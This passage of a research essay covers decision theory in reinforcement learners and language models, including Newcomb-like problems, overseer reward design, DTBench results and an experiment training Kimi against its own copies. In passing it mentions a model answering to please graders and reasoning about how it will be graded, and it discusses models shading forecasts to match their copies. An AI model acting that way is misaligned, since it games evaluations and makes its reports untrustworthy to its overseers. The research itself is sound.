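q(a | π) ≥ q(b | π) for every action b.

An agent that knows it is following a strongly ratifiable policy has no reason to prefer a different action. In the example above, always two-boxing is the only such policy.

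Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate and it eventually takes the action it rates highest almost every time. In Q-learning and similar methods that store values in a table, the estimates become accurate if the learner keeps trying every action, uses suitable learning rates and the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps. Such an environment always has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that an accurate public forecast exists.

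If depositors react to a forecaster's policy and not to its individual reports, a ratifiable policy for the forecaster corresponds to a performatively stable forecast. In the bank run, that forecast is 1/3.

If two copies with the same policy publish their forecasts, the only ratifiable report is 0.25, the same as for causal oracles, because one copy's report doesn't change the other's. More generally, if both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

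A learner can also converge to an inferior ratifiable policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' games, two players with the same policy get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A one third of the time are all ratifiable.

The conclusion is weaker for a learner that stops exploring. Bell and colleagues show that the actions it keeps taking must be equally good, but the ones it has abandoned could be better. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. For example, a learner might have tried two-boxing only while it was mostly two-boxing, and estimated its value at about 5. If it then switches to one-boxing and gets 10 each time, it may never find out that two-boxing would now bring 15.

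### Learners that never settle

Some value-based learners don't converge to any policy. In the problem where Death predicts whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, and so the only one these learners could converge to, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it currently values most, except for a shrinking share of random choices, always favours one city, so it can't converge to that policy.

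A softmax learner does better because its action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there, while surviving in either city gives 10. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. The learner reliably reached this policy if its choices became less random slowly enough.

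Softmax learners fail on other problems too. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner, and a win scores 1 while a loss scores -10. Bell and colleagues found that the learners they tested kept switching between actions. They suspect that such learners never converge in this game but have not proved it.

The theorems cover learners that assign a value to each action, but not policy gradients or systems that plan with a model of the world. If a learner instead assigned values to whole policies, its estimate for one-boxing would include the predictor's response, so it would end up following EDT, like Oesterheld's agent that repeats whatever has gone well. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. The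 paper describes an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them.

### What the overseer sees

The way an overseer calculates rewards can also determine which theory an agent appears to follow. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to get the highest score from an overseer. He uses them as a model of reinforcement learning in which the reward function is the overseer.

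Let U be the value of what happens, a the agent's action and o what the overseer observes. An overseer can set the reward R to either

E[U | a, o] or E[U | do(a), o],

which are the estimates that EDT and CDT use to compare actions. The agent in turn chooses the action with the highest value of either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. There are therefore two decision theories at work, and they can conflict.

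Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer bases the reward only on how much money there is at the end, the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, and one that follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box.

If the overseer sees only the choice, she has to estimate how much money the agent gets. If she uses EDT's formula, she rewards one-boxing with 900,000 and two-boxing with 101,000. The choice directly causes the reward, so even a CDT agent one-boxes. If she uses CDT's formula and assumes a 50% chance that the million is there, she rewards one-boxing with 500,000 and two-boxing with 501,000, so even an EDT agent two-boxes.

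| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | two-box | two-box |
| CDT | EDT | two-box | one-box |
| EDT | CDT | one-box | two-box |
| EDT | EDT | one-box | one-box |

Oesterheld proves that this pattern holds for Newcomb-like problems in general when the overseer relies only on the agent's action or only on the action's results. If the overseer uses both, developers may have to make the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory.

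An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that, once the agent has acted, E[U | a, o] is the most accurate estimate of what the agent achieved. But if she sees only the agent's choice and bases the reward on that estimate, the agent will one-box, which she considers a mistake. To get the decision she wants, she has to base the reward on an estimate she considers inaccurate.

Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should assign rewards before the overseer sees any results. These rewards may slow learning because they are less accurate. In the bank run, the Brier score depends on whether a run happens, so the forecaster's own decision theory determines whether it takes its copy into account.

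The analysis assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. It leaves open which decision theory reinforcement learning produces. Bell and colleagues partly answer that question for value-based learners.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world, whereas standard theories of reinforcement learning treat the agent as separate from its environment. Embedded agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they are uncertain about themselves in the same way as about everything else.

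Suppose such an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets nothing. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the same algorithm and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the other player cooperates half the time. If the agent treats its own action as evidence about the algorithm, cooperating is worth

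0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.70

and defecting is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.40.

The agent therefore cooperates, and it would do so whenever the chance of a shared algorithm was above about 43%.

Meulemans and colleagues show that self-prediction lets agents reason about others that run similar algorithms. This leads to new definitions of equilibrium and allows forms of cooperation that agents cannot reach if they treat themselves as separate from the world. They also study ideal agents that start from a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable world and favours simple ones. Such agents can form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions of each other's predictions, to any depth.

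No computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly, so these results describe an ideal. They show that learning and cooperation between similar agents are compatible, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such agents.

### What language models say

The main test of language models' decision theory is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and he and his colleagues described the dataset in a 2024 paper. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench now has 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers (for example, what EDT recommends in a certain situation), and 130 attitude questions, which don't (for example, whether to one-box). Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right.

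*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) summarises the 2024 result that models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to one-box. One-boxing also correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The post also mentions a test from June 2025 in which every model one-boxed.

Models have since become very good at the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. If Fable 5 refused a question, they used an answer from Claude Opus 5. Their index of reasoning ability leaves out the attitude questions.

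Anthropic used the dataset in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on that report, describes a nearly linear relationship between capability and agreement with EDT across Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on capability but did not give the EDT answer to every attitude question. Anthropic doesn't publish this measurement for every model. The table of contents in its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists no evaluation of decision theory.

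The correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads models to EDT. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their training data may include more discussions of these puzzles, or their training may have differed in other ways. A model may also give whatever answer it expects a grader to prefer. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, although the effect on its behaviour seemed modest.

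### EDT or FDT

A high EDT score on DTBench doesn't necessarily mean a model favours EDT. One of the dataset's creators points out in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the questions. The commentary argues that the scores probably reflect something closer to FDT, and notes that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly.

Answers to direct questions also favour FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. The early-2026 test in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* added the smoking lesion problem and found that the major models one-box but choose to smoke. That combination fits FDT, but also fits EDT if Eells and Jeffrey are right that deliberation removes the evidence about the lesion.

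The questions on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT provide less support for FDT. A member of the dataset's team reviewed them and set aside 16 that also tested something else. In one, an AI assistant notices that a colleague's program will train an agent to follow CDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

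That left 17 questions. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so a preference for FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from that answer. The two theories differ on two questions because FDT doesn't update on observations, and on one because the question mentions EDT by name. The remaining question was unclear. The team plans to add more questions that test updatelessness separately.

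### Training a model against its copies

The tests above record what models say about decision problems, which may differ from what they do when their choices have consequences. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model's choices and then measured its stated views. They had Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

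In one prompt, two vendors must each choose to "hold" or "slash". Early in training, Kimi first reasoned that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does. It then considered that the other vendor was the same model reading the same text, concluded that their choices would match, and chose to hold.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and gave each one its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its score is

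(11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47.

A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60.

The group's average is 0.75, so training favours defection. The same is true for any mixed group, because a defector always scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperator. A group in which every answer cooperates has a higher average than one in which every answer defects, but training compares answers only within a group. In either of these groups, every answer's score equals the average, so nothing changes.

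Each answer is scored against opponents drawn from the policy, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, and changing the answer doesn't change those opponents. The training method is a policy gradient, which Bell and colleagues' theorems don't cover, but it also favours the causal answer, defection. If the researchers had instead scored each answer against an exact duplicate of itself, the same payoffs would have favoured cooperation, which would have earned 1 while defection earned 0.

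Training Kimi on choices in one type of game also changed its answers to abstract questions. After 70 training steps on 32 prompts, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 moved the other way.

The size of the change depended on the wording, so a single question is a poor measure of a model's views. Before training, none of Kimi's answers called it irrational to cooperate with a copy, and afterwards 18 of 20 did. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, all 20 answers were no, both before and after training. LessWrong is a discussion site whose users typically favour one-boxing, and Kimi's reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with them.

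One commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thinks FDT would probably also recommend defection in this experiment. If so, the training did not reward CDT in particular. Kimi may have moved towards CDT because the argument for defecting is simpler under CDT, or because people associate CDT with defection.

The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games like this one, although more general training with several agents could have a similar, weaker effect. They don't know how large that effect would be, and later training might easily reverse it.

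### Forecasts shared among copies

Nobody appears to have published a test of how language models forecast when their own forecasts and those of their copies affect the outcome. A model's views on Newcomb's problem may not predict how it forecasts in these cases. It could endorse FDT in discussion and still report an honest probability when asked for a forecast. It could also say it follows CDT but shade its forecasts to match a copy's.

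Researchers could use the bank run as a test. They could tell a model that the risk of a run is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the average published forecast, that the readers are divided equally among copies of the model, and that each copy gets its own Brier score. They could then vary the number of copies.

| What the model takes into account | One copy | Two copies | A hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
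| Causal influence only | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Causal and acausal influence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With one copy, a model that reports 0% could be counting only its causal influence, or both its causal and acausal influence. Adding copies would show which. A model that reports 33% in all three cases might be ignoring its influence, or it might understand its influence and report truthfully anyway.

A prompt that states the formula could also turn the task into a maths problem. The answers would then show what a model can calculate, but the model might forecast differently when real people read its forecasts. Researchers could make the incentives real by training the model on its scores, but this could change the decision procedure they want to measure. If they sampled forecasts in groups and scored them against each other, as in the Kimi experiment, training on the two-copy version would push the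 forecasts towards about 25%. This would make a model that had been reporting 0% more accurate and one that had been reporting 33% less accurate.
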